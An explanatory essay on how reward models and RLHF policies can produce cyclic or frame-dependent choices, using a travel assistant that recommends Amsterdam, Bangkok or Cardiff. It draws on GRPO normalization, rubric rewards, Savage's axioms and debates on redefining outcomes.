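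A developer could therefore add 5 to both rewards on the prompt offering Amsterdam and Bangkok without changing how well the reward model fits or what the assistant recommends. So a reward's overall level on a prompt is not evidence that the assistant likes a city more in one conversation than in another. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, and that developers need some convention, such as a fixed average, to set the level.

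This freedom lets the reward for the same city vary from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't explain the cycle. The cycle comes from the order in which each prompt's rewards place the cities, and adding the same number to both rewards on a prompt doesn't change that order. Suppose Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff earn 2, 1 and 0 on every prompt, and the developer adds 10 to both rewards on the prompt offering Cardiff and Amsterdam. Amsterdam now earns 2 in one conversation and 12 in another, yet every choice still follows the ranking. For the same reason, no choice of f(x) can remove the cycle in the annotators' example.

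### Normalizing rewards within a group

GRPO, the training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, discards levels by design. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁, …, r_G, it replaces each reward with

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that this suits reward models, since they too learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the mean removes any f(x).

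Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose four of sixteen responses to the third holiday prompt recommend Cardiff and earn 0.693, while the other twelve recommend Amsterdam and earn 0. The normalized rewards are 1.73 for Cardiff and −0.58 for Amsterdam. These normalized rewards would be the same if Cardiff earned only 0.01. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two responses, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards matters.

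This makes weak cycles more of a concern. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and no normalization, a reward difference of 0.01 moves an even split to about 52.5 to 47.5. Under GRPO, the same difference can produce a strong preference. For questions with two answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun derive a minimum probability for the better-rewarded answer that depends only on the weight of the penalty. They suggest that with a weight of 0.04, the default in a widely used software library, the reward may largely determine which answer the policy gives. An error in the reward model that would otherwise have little effect could then decide which city the assistant recommends. When each response has a fixed reward, normalization preserves the order of the responses within a prompt, so it can strengthen a cycle already present in the rewards but cannot create one.

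### Annotators, rubrics and forms of question

In the example above, the same three people judged every prompt. If each of them judged a different prompt, the comparisons could be unanimous and still form the cycle. The comparisons alone may not reveal such differences in taste. If annotators split evenly on all three pairs, half could hold one ranking and half its reverse, or equal numbers could hold each of the six possible rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and that identifying these types requires rankings of at least three responses.

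Developers can also change the standard of judgment from prompt to prompt on purpose. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k s(c_k, x, y)

where c_k is a criterion from the rubric for prompt x, w_k is its weight and s is the score that a grader, often another language model, gives the response on that criterion. They distinguish methods that apply one fixed set of principles to all prompts, such as Constitutional AI, from methods that write a new rubric for each prompt.

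If one rubric graded every recommendation by flight time, weather and price, with fixed weights and scores that depended only on the city, each city would have a single total and no cycle could arise. A cycle becomes possible when each prompt has its own rubric. The rubric for comparing Amsterdam and Bangkok might stress flight time, the one for Bangkok and Cardiff weather, and the one for Cardiff and Amsterdam price. Each would be a reasonable standard for a holiday, but together they could reward the cycle. Even with a fixed rubric, a cycle could arise if the grader's scores vary with the wording of the prompt.

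*Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run of this kind with 402 prompts, each with its own expert-written criteria (7.44 on average). A language model graded a smaller model's responses, and the share of criteria met on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This score measures how well each answer meets its own prompt's criteria, so it would rise the same way whether or not the answers to different prompts fit a single ranking.

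The form of the question annotators answer can also affect the learned reward. Standard reward models assume that the odds between two responses stay the same whichever other responses are offered, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's choices between texts violate it. For example, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make someone who is equally likely to prefer either animal less likely to answer "dog", but the assumption implies that it would. In their experiment, annotators chose among four answers, one concise and three more informative. Even when a large majority favoured informative answers, the fitted reward was higher for the concise one.

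Suppose 60% of annotators like informative answers and 40% like concise ones. When they compare one answer of each kind, 60% choose the informative answer, and it gets a reward 0.41 higher. When they choose among three informative answers and one concise answer, the informative answers split the 60% and get 20% each, while the concise answer gets 40% and a reward 0.69 higher. A developer who used pairs for some prompts and lists of four for others could teach a reward model opposite orderings, even though the annotators' tastes stayed the same. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced with pairs, the usual format.

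### Models that represent cycles explicitly

Some researchers think human preferences really do contain cycles, and that a reward model should be able to express them. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the usual method on the grounds that a single reward cannot capture cyclic patterns and that annotators differ. The alternative is to model the comparison directly, giving each pair of responses a score s(y₁, y₂) that need not be the difference between two rewards.

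The General Preference Model does this by giving each response a vector of numbers. With two numbers per response, it can place three cities at equal distances around a circle. The score of one city against another is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With Amsterdam at 0°, Bangkok at 120° and Cardiff at 240°, each city scores 0.8 × sin 120° = 0.693 against the next, which reproduces the annotators' votes within a single prompt. But no point on this circle beats all three cities, so the model could not represent a fourth city that everyone preferred. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that using more numbers per response helps, but that for any fixed number, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an option that beats every member.

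Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

s(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + v₁ᵀ W v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two responses' vectors, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. Suppose the log-odds are 1.2 for Amsterdam over Bangkok, 0.6 for Bangkok over Cardiff and 0.3 for Cardiff over Amsterdam. They sum to 2.1, so the cyclic part is 0.7 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, which sum to zero and are the differences between ordinary rewards of 0.3 for Amsterdam, −0.1 for Cardiff and −0.2 for Bangkok. For the three annotators' votes, the ordinary rewards would all be zero.

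This separation requires the cyclic part to average to zero over the possible responses, which Huang and colleagues ensure by assuming that the vectors point evenly in all directions. They also assume that swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the score. Annotators who favour whichever response they read first would violate this second assumption, as would the raters in the two-frame example if the assistant's answers kept the customer's order. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, adding the cyclic part raised one small model's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points over its baseline. A gain of this size is weak evidence that real preferences are cyclic, since the added vectors also make the model more flexible in other ways.

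A model of pairwise preferences gives the policy no single reward to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback instead sets up a game between two policies, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes as

max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If a customer asked about all three cities at once and the annotators split as in the table, the solution would recommend each city a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the solution randomizes among responses exactly when no single response beats each of the others by a majority.

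When the choice is between only two cities, a majority always prefers one of them. A policy trained with Nash learning therefore always recommends Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff and Cardiff over Amsterdam, as does the policy with the highest expected reward.

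## A consistent ranking of policies without a consistent ranking of outcomes

The travel assistant can answer its three holiday questions in eight ways, and J ranks all eight, with some ties and no loops. Yet the policy at the top of this ranking chooses in a cycle. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty helps explain how both can be true. One of its axioms is that an agent can rank whole plans of action, and another is that outcomes keep the same ranking whatever the circumstances. The training objective always satisfies the first axiom, but whether it satisfies the second depends on the rewards.

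### Policies as acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances in a gamble as given. Savage wanted to cover decisions in which the agent has only its own beliefs about what will happen. His theory starts from states, which are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, going out without an umbrella is the act that leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there are probabilities P for the states and utilities u for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

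U(f) = Σ_s P(s) u(f(s))

In training, the prompt plays the part of the state, since the assistant has no control over which customer writes next. A deterministic policy, one that always answers the same prompt in the same way, is an act, because it assigns an outcome π(x) to every prompt x. Let u_x(o) be the reward for bringing about outcome o on prompt x. If several responses to x have the same outcome, take the highest of their rewards, since the best policy would use that response. The objective is then

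J(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) u_x(π(x))

This differs from Savage's formula only in that the utility function has a subscript, so the same week in Cardiff may be worth 1 on one prompt and 0 on another. Economists call such a utility function state-dependent.

Savage also assumed that any outcome could occur in any state, whereas a prompt limits the policy to its menu. With three cities and three prompts, Savage would count 27 acts. Only eight of them are policies, because the other 19 recommend a city to some customer who did not ask about it. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, criticize the assumption using Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. A six-egg omelet is a possible outcome, so the theory requires an act that produces one even when the sixth egg is rotten. They show that for problems with finitely many events,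 acts and outcomes, two constant acts (acts with the same outcome in every state) are enough, provided the two are not equally good.

The holiday example has no constant act, because no city is on all three menus. The two-frame example has two constant acts, because every customer chooses between Amsterdam and Bangkok.

### Checking three axioms

The two-frame example, in which 70% of customers mention Amsterdam first and the raters reward whichever city comes first, allows four deterministic policies.

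| Answer when Amsterdam comes first | Answer when Bangkok comes first | J |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Bangkok | 1 |
| Amsterdam | Amsterdam | 0.7 |
| Bangkok | Bangkok | 0.3 |
| Bangkok | Amsterdam | 0 |

Savage's first axiom, P1, is that the agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive. The training objective J ranks policies consistently in this sense, whatever the rewards are, because it gives every policy a number and numbers are ordered.

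P2 is separability. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some set of states, then which of them is better does not depend on what those shared outcomes are. For two policies f and g that differ only on a set E of prompts,

J(f) − J(g) = Σ_{x∈E} ρ(x) [u_x(f(x)) − u_x(g(x))]

The shared answers cancel, as they did in the proof that a developer can optimize each prompt separately. In the table, switching from Amsterdam to Bangkok for the customers who mention Bangkok first adds 0.3, whichever city the other customers get.

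P2 can fail if the reward for an answer to one prompt depends on the answer to another, as it does with the consistency bonus of Zheng and colleagues. Suppose the assistant gains 0.2 when its answers in the two frames match and loses 0.2 when they differ. The scores in the table become 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2. The better answer for customers who mention Bangkok first is now whichever city the other customers get.

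P3, state-independence, requires an agent to rank two outcomes the same way whether they occur in every state, as constant acts, or only in some states, with everything else held fixed. Null states, which never affect the agent's preferences, are exempt. In the table, Amsterdam for everyone scores 0.7 and Bangkok for everyone scores 0.3, so P3 requires Amsterdam to be the better answer in each frame. But P3 fails, because switching from Bangkok to Amsterdam for the customers who mention Bangkok first lowers the score from 1 to 0.7.

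The same thing happens whenever the same two outcomes have opposite reward orderings on two prompts with positive frequencies. However J ranks the two constant policies, its ranking differs from the reward ordering on at least one of those prompts. If the reward ordering of outcomes is the same on every prompt, P3 holds, whatever the sizes of the rewards.

In the cycle, each pair of cities is on only one menu, so no two prompts rank the same pair differently. The conflict appears when the developer tries to assign the missing rewards, such as the reward for recommending Cardiff to a customer choosing between Amsterdam and Bangkok. Each prompt would then rank all three cities, and P3 would require the three rankings to be identical. That single ranking would have to place Amsterdam above Bangkok, Bangkok above Cardiff and Cardiff above Amsterdam, which is impossible whatever rewards the developer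 chooses.

P3 can fail without the failure showing in the best policy's choices. If every menu includes Amsterdam and Amsterdam ranks first for every prompt, the best policy recommends Amsterdam to everyone, even if the order of Bangkok and Cardiff differs between prompts.

### Two kinds of dominance

Savage motivated both P2 and P3 with the story of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy. Savage called the idea behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle and left it informal. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that it can be made precise in two ways. Given P1, one version is equivalent to P2 and the other to P3.

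In both versions, the agent divides the states into groups and compares two acts, f and g, group by group. If f is at least as good in every group, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better in some group that matters, it is strictly better overall. The versions differ in what "better in a group" means:

- For P2, f is better in a group if replacing g's outcomes with f's there is an improvement, with the outcomes in all other states held fixed.
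- For P3, f is better in a group if its outcome there is better than g's when the agent compares the two as constant acts. (Here each act must have a single outcome throughout the group.)

To derive the first condition from P2, we start with f and replace its outcomes with g's, one group at a time. By assumption, no single replacement is an improvement when the outcomes elsewhere are some fixed set, and by P2, it does not matter what those other outcomes are. So no step in the chain is an improvement, and the condition follows by transitivity. The derivation from P3 uses the same chain, but needs P3 at each step to turn a comparison of constant acts into a comparison within one group.

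Neither P2 nor P3 implies the other. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that expected utility with a state-dependent ranking of outcomes satisfies P2 but not P3. J has this form when the ranking of outcomes differs between prompts. Some theories that allow for Allais's choices satisfy P3 but not P2.

They also isolate the part of P3 that does not follow from P2. For the travel assistant, this part applies to a policy that recommends Amsterdam to everyone, with the customers divided into two non-null groups. It requires that switching one group to Bangkok leaves the policy at least as good as before if and only if switching the other group instead does. The two-frame example violates this requirement because one switch raises the score from 0.7 to 1 and the other lowers it to 0.

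For preferences that satisfy P2, they also prove that P3 is equivalent to a condition that looks much weaker, obvious dominance with a clause added for strict preference. Under obvious dominance, f is at least as good as g if the worst outcome of f is at least as good as the best outcome of g. An objective that satisfies P2 but violates P3 must therefore violate this condition too. In the table, J scores the policy of always recommending Amsterdam above the policy of always recommending Bangkok, so it ranks Amsterdam as the better outcome. The worst outcome of always recommending Amsterdam is therefore as good as the best outcome of following the customer's order, since both are Amsterdam. Obvious dominance requires the first policy to score at least as high as the second, but the first scores 0.7 and the second scores 1.

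This is less irrational than it sounds, because "better" here refers to the ranking of the constant policies, which is an average over all customers. That average doesn't show that the raters scored Bangkok higher whenever Bangkok came first.

### Prompt frequency and reward scale

J's ranking of the constant policies also depends on the size of the rewards on each prompt. If the right answer earned 3 instead of 1 when Bangkok came first, Bangkok for everyone would score 0.9 and Amsterdam for everyone would still score 0.7. Their ranking would reverse, as it would if about 56% of customers mentioned Bangkok first and every right answer earned the same reward.

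A prompt's frequency and reward scale affect the expected reward J only through their product. Suppose one prompt makes up 20% of training and a right answer to it earns 4, while another makes up 80% and a right answer earns 1. A right answer to either prompt adds 0.8 to the expected reward (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the prompts were equally common and a right answer to either earned 1.6, each would again add 0.8, so every policy would have the same score as before.

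Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general argument in one line. If q is any other set of positive frequencies, then

ρ(x) u_x(o) = q(x) × [ρ(x) / q(x)] u_x(o)

so multiplying the utilities on each prompt by ρ(x)/q(x) makes up for the change in frequencies. The factor is positive, so each prompt still ranks its outcomes in the same order, and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. A developer therefore cannot repair a failure of P3 by sampling some prompts more often.

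The argument also applies to prompts where J does not depend on the policy's answer. An observer who knew only the ranking of policies could not tell whether such a prompt never occurs in training or occurs with the same reward for every outcome.

With a KL penalty, frequency and scale are no longer equivalent, because the optimal policy on a prompt depends on the size of its rewards but not on how often the prompt appears. In the example above, suppose that β = 1, each prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference policy gives them equally often. With rewards of 4 and 1, the odds of a right answer are about 55 to 1 on the rarer prompt and 2.7 to 1 on the common one. With rewards of 1.6 on both, they are about 5 to 1 on each. The standard form of GRPO, which divides out the scale of the rewards within each group, also treats the two cases differently.

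### What bets can reveal about beliefs

Savage's theorem identifies a single set of probabilities that fits an agent's choices only if utilities must be the same in every state. Without that requirement, any positive probabilities would fit if the utilities were adjusted to compensate, so the choices would not reveal the agent's beliefs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Edi Karni, among others, developed this objection. Baccelli cites Seidenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that the assumption of state-independent utility cannot be expressed in terms of preferences over acts. Savage's axiom P3 rules out some forms of state-dependence, but no axiom about acts could rule out a change in the scale of utilities that leaves every choice the same.

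The best-known example comes from the economist Robert Aumann's correspondence with Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. In all four cases, x dollars are worth x to him if she survives. Each case has a counterpart in rewards.

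| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Value of x dollars | Savage axiom that fails | Counterpart in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | P4 | Two prompts rank outcomes alike but space them differently |
| Ascetic | −x | P3 | Two prompts rank outcomes in opposite orders |
| Devastated | constant | none | All outcomes tie on one prompt |
| Downhearted | x/2 | none | Rewards are half as large on one prompt |

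The cautious Mr. Smith violates P4, another of Savage's axioms, which says that the size of the prize should not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. He thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and he values a prize at its dollar amount if she survives but at the square root of that amount if she dies. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she survives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on the other event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9).

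Mr. Smith, an ascetic, thinks a woman has a two-thirds chance of surviving. He would accept a dollar paid whatever happens, but would turn down a dollar paid only if she dies. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would have to conclude that he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event.

The downhearted Mr. Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, but a dollar is worth only half as much to him if she dies. Savage's method would therefore attribute to him the belief that her chance is two-thirds. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so they give no sign that this figure is wrong.

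Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a way to separate belief from utility. Ordinary choices give a value for each combination of state and outcome, which is the product of a probability and a utility. Mr. Smith then states his preferences between imaginary lotteries with prizes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The lotteries come with their own probabilities, so his beliefs play no part and these preferences reveal his utilities. Dividing the values by the utilities gives his probabilities, except for states in which no outcome matters to him. Baccelli notes the drawback that Mr. Smith must compare situations in which his wife has different chances of survival, a choice he could never face.

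A developer can count how often each prompt appears in the training data, so they do not need this method for that.

### Whether rationality requires state-independence

Savage argued for state-independence in a 1950 letter to the economist Paul Samuelson, who doubted that rational choices must maximize expected utility. If one action's consequence is never worse than another's and is better in some possible event, Savage wrote, "any sane preferer" would choose the first action. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), this sentence finally persuaded Samuelson. Baccelli and Hartmann argue that it is an instance of P3, although economists now usually reserve the name "sure-thing principle" for P2. They report a widespread view that P2 is the most contentious of the rationality requirements specific to uncertainty, while this kind of dominance is almost beyond dispute. On that view,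 an objective that satisfies P2 but violates P3 violates the requirement that is harder to reject.

Baccelli and Hartmann add that this kind of dominance depends on the assumption that outcomes have the same ranking in every state. Baccelli's paper on Mr. Smith compares P3 to a rule that a society may prefer one option to another only if every member does. The reverse rule, that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer, is much easier to accept. J always satisfies the counterpart of the reverse rule, because if Amsterdam earns more than Bangkok on every prompt, then Amsterdam for everyone scores higher than Bangkok for everyone. P3 also requires the ranking on every prompt to match the ranking of the constant policies. Baccelli points out that economists who study insurance routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health, without treating such people as irrational.

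Savage's reason for P3 also weakens the case for applying it to training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he needed outcomes to be equally desirable in every state so that he could infer beliefs from preferences. The developer already knows the frequencies, so that reason does not apply, and only the argument from dominance remains.

The strength of that argument depends on what the outcomes leave out. In the encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, so P3 would be implausible if the outcome were simply "I drink lemonade this weekend". Savage's answer was to describe outcomes more fully, for example by including the weather. A similar reply could be given for the customer who cannot stand heat. In the two-frame example, however, the prompts differ only in their frame, so the violation of P3 is much harder to defend by comparing it to insurance or the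 weather.

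## Whether a choice that depends on the prompt is an inconsistency

There is an obvious defence of the cyclic travel assistant. It recommends Amsterdam when the alternative is Bangkok and rejects Amsterdam when the alternative is Cardiff. If these are two different outcomes, each of which happens to involve Amsterdam, then its three answers fit a ranking after all. From best to worst, the ranking is:

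Amsterdam (offered with Bangkok), Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam (offered with Cardiff)

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that the same move can remove any preference cycle. If nothing limits how finely an observer may divide outcomes, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.

If a city counts as a different outcome in each question where it appears, requiring the answers to fit a ranking no longer rules out any pattern of answers. The three cities become six outcomes, which can be ranked in 720 ways, and each of the eight patterns of answers, cyclic or not, fits exactly 90 of those rankings. If each city counts as a single outcome, the two cyclic patterns fit no ranking.

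### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the general form of the defence in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let h be a history, meaning everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let a be an action. For any deterministic policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy receives 1 at every step, so it maximizes this utility function. For an assistant that answers one prompt and stops, h is the prompt and a is the response. The reward that produced the holiday cycle is an example of this construction because it assigns 1 to each of the cyclic policy's answers and 0 to every other answer.

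For longer episodes, the utility function needs a small change. Suppose a policy switches the agent off at the first step but would keep it working if it were still running after that. Following the policy gives a total utility of 1, while departing from it once and then following it for ten steps gives 10. A utility function that gives nothing after the first departure from the policy avoids this problem.

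Shah was answering the argument that highly intelligent AI systems will maximize expected utility and will therefore pursue goals. Its premise is that an agent that does not maximize expected utility must be using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Shah objects to the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals. A robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", but neither seems to have a goal.

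Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still useful. As Shah explains, an agent with probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes can use it to choose between gambles. But the theorem does not constrain the agent's behavior when each outcome is an entire history and the observer knows only which history the agent chose.

An observer can't use this construction to predict the policy's choices, because they have to know what the policy does before writing down U. Suppose the assistant has recommended Amsterdam over Bangkok and Bangkok over Cardiff. If it has a ranking of cities, it will recommend Amsterdam over Cardiff, but if its outcomes are pairs of a city and a menu, it could recommend either one.

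The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions to this problem. Some theorists restrict the descriptions, either by looking for the simplest account that fits the agent's attitudes as a whole or by ruling that a reasonable agent would not care about certain differences. Others accept that every agent fits the theory and use it to organize a description of what the agent believes and wants. On that view, calling the cyclic assistant consistent is harmless but does not help a developer predict what the assistant will do next.

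### Snapshots and histories

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses whether defining outcomes more coarsely would restore the requirement. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at one moment, and the agent could have stayed where it was, these choices are incoherent. If outcomes are whole histories, the choices can be coherent, because the agent may have wanted a round trip.

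Preferences over whole histories can permit any behaviour, but preferences over snapshots of the world at a single moment exclude some reasonable aims. For example, a writer may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and no snapshot need contain enough information to show whether she succeeded. Snapshots also never recur exactly. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so even the round trip does not strictly end where it began.

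People ignore such details in daily life. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, even though the second time they remember having refused. Ngo concludes that coherence makes sense only relative to the features people consider important, and would stop using it to predict behaviour. In a note added later, Ngo expresses doubt about the two definitions but stands by the broad argument.

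The point about memory is a weaker objection to a test of the travel assistant, because a tester can ask the same fixed model the three questions in separate conversations, so that no answer can affect the next. The prompts still differ because they offer different cities, and somebody has to judge whether those differences matter.

### When two outcomes count as different

Dividing one outcome into several sometimes seems entirely proper. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, but taking the big apple is rude only if it leaves the host with the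 small one. If taking the big apple rudely and taking it politely count as different outcomes, the cycle disappears.

Other cases are less clear. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a buyer compares three cars in pairs. Speed stands out in the first comparison, safety in the second, and beauty in the third. The annotator who chose between cities by flight time, weather and price followed the same pattern. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why such preferences should be transitive. Another philosopher, John Broome, replies that if the comparison changes something about the car as the buyer sees it, the description of the car should include that change, and if it changes nothing, the car's desirability should stay the same.

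Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains. Dividing "home" into a cowardly and a blameless version removes the cycle. Broome saw that transitivity would rule nothing out if theorists could make every such division, so he proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, a theorist can keep the finer outcomes and require an agent to be indifferent between any two that lack such a difference.

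Broome's limit would allow Maurice's division if cowardice really makes staying at home worse. It would disallow "Amsterdam (offered with Bangkok)" if the customer's week in Amsterdam is the same whatever the alternative. The limit also conflicts with the usual view in decision theory that preferences can be irrational only in combination, because it implies that some preferences are irrational on their own.

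Filipović doubts that the rule can settle hard cases. Suppose Maurice says that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Under the rule, "home and feeling silly" is a separate outcome if silliness makes a preference rational, but whether it does is the question in dispute.

James Dreier tried to avoid judging Maurice's reasons by asking what else Maurice prefers. Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice, as he would if Rome were the alternative, and compare that with mountaineering. He could never actually face this choice, because having mountaineering as an option makes staying at home cowardly. If he prefers staying at home without the cowardice to mountaineering, his preferences are transitive.

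Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. In any circumstances, she would rather ski than stay at home, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Filipović gives the opposite case with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb hates Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes them when the alternative is Renault. He can have every imaginary preference that Dreier requires and still choose in a circle.

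A developer could apply Dreier's test to the travel assistant by describing the impossible choice in words. But the assistant's reply would be a response to one more prompt, and it might not reveal a preference behind the other answers.

Mamou thinks a description must contain everything relevant to the agent before anyone applies the theory, so there is nothing to add afterwards. A separate theory then gives the rules for a good description. Filipović replies that Herb does care about the pairing, so his full description would include it and he would still pass. He thinks limits based on the agent's own concerns allow too much, and limits from outside need a theory of what is worth caring about. He suggests giving up the finer divisions and accepting that transitivity is required in some domains but not others.

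This suggestion suits the evaluation of a trained policy, because a developer does not need a universal theory of rational preference. The developer knows what the assistant is for and can decide, before seeing its answers, which differences between holidays count. If only the city counts for customers who give no other details, the cyclic assistant is inconsistent by that standard. A developer with another purpose could set a different standard, but would also have to set it in advance.

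### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein add the frame to the description of the choice instead of dividing the outcomes. Their extended choice function, c(A, f), selects one element from each menu A under each frame f. They call it a Salient Consideration function if each frame f has its own ordering, ≻_f, and c(A, f) is always the best element of A according to ≻_f.

A policy that maximizes reward prompt by prompt has this form when the frame alone selects the reward ordering. Write each prompt as a pair (A, f), and let u_f(o) be the reward for outcome o in frame f. If there are no ties, the optimal policy chooses

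c(A, f) = the outcome o in A with the highest u_f(o)

In the holiday example, suppose the wording of each question shows which of the three groups of raters will score it. The wording is then the frame, and each group's taste determines the ordering for its frame. If the questions instead differ only in their menus, they share one frame and therefore one ordering. A single ordering cannot produce the cycle, so in that case the cyclic policy is not a Salient Consideration function.

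Limited attention can also break the pattern. Suppose an assistant likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, but considers only the first two cities in alphabetical order from those it is offered. It picks Bangkok when offered all three, because it never considers Cardiff. If the customer drops Amsterdam from the list, the assistant picks Cardiff. Removing Amsterdam changes the answer even though the assistant had not chosen it and the frame is the same.

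Salant and Rubinstein next imagine an observer who sees menus and choices but cannot see frames. For each menu, the observer records every outcome that the agent chooses in at least one frame. They prove two results about when a ranking reproduces these records for a Salient Consideration function:

- A transitive ranking, possibly with gaps, does so if the following holds. Whenever the agent chooses x from menu A in some frame and from menu B in some frame, there is a frame in which it chooses x from the two menus combined.
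- A complete and transitive ranking does so under a stronger condition. Whenever the agent chooses x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and A also contains y, there is a frame in which it chooses x from the two menus combined.

In both results, x ranks above y exactly when the agent chooses x over y in every frame. Conversely, any ranking of either kind produces the same records as some Salient Consideration function that meets the corresponding condition.

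A bias towards default options meets only the weaker condition. Suppose Amsterdam is worth 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, and the city that the prompt names as the default gets a bonus of 1.5. Amsterdam beats Bangkok when Amsterdam is the default (2.5 to 2), and Bangkok beats Cardiff when Bangkok is the default (3.5 to 3), but Amsterdam loses to Cardiff even as the default (2.5 to 3). The observer can recover only that Cardiff ranks above Amsterdam, because the choice between Bangkok and either of the others depends on which city is the default.

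Some frame effects produce choices that no ranking can reproduce. Suppose the assistant ranks the cities Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff when the prompt opens with a greeting, and in reverse when it does not. Bangkok beats Cardiff with the greeting and Amsterdam without it, but the assistant never chooses Bangkok when all three cities are on offer.

The assistant that recommends whichever of two cities comes first meets even the stronger condition. The resulting ranking ties Amsterdam and Bangkok, so it doesn't help predict the assistant's next answer. Salant and Rubinstein warn that such a tie need not mean indifference, since it may come from the procedure the agent uses to choose. They also show that when some agents' choices depend on the frame, an observer records every option on every menu as chosen and so learns nothing about how the agent decides.

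Their results also assume a choice for every menu in every frame. If each of the three groups of raters scored every menu, every city on a menu would win in some frame, and the observer would record a three-way tie. When each menu appears in only one frame, the observer records a cycle instead.

### An allergy and the order of the options

Suppose the travel assistant normally recommends Bangkok over Amsterdam but recommends Amsterdam to a customer who mentions a severe peanut allergy, because peanuts are common in Thai cooking. Like the other customer's dislike of heat, the allergy is relevant information, which Salant and Rubinstein do not count as part of the frame. Both recommendations are consistent with a single ranking of outcomes if the outcomes include the customer's health.

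Now suppose that the assistant changes its recommendation because the customer wrote "Bangkok or Amsterdam" instead of "Amsterdam or Bangkok". Someone could include the order in the outcome too, and "prefers the city mentioned first" would predict later answers. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to separate this case from the allergy case. The cases differ because an allergy can affect how good a week in Bangkok is for the customer, but the order in which she typed the two names can't.

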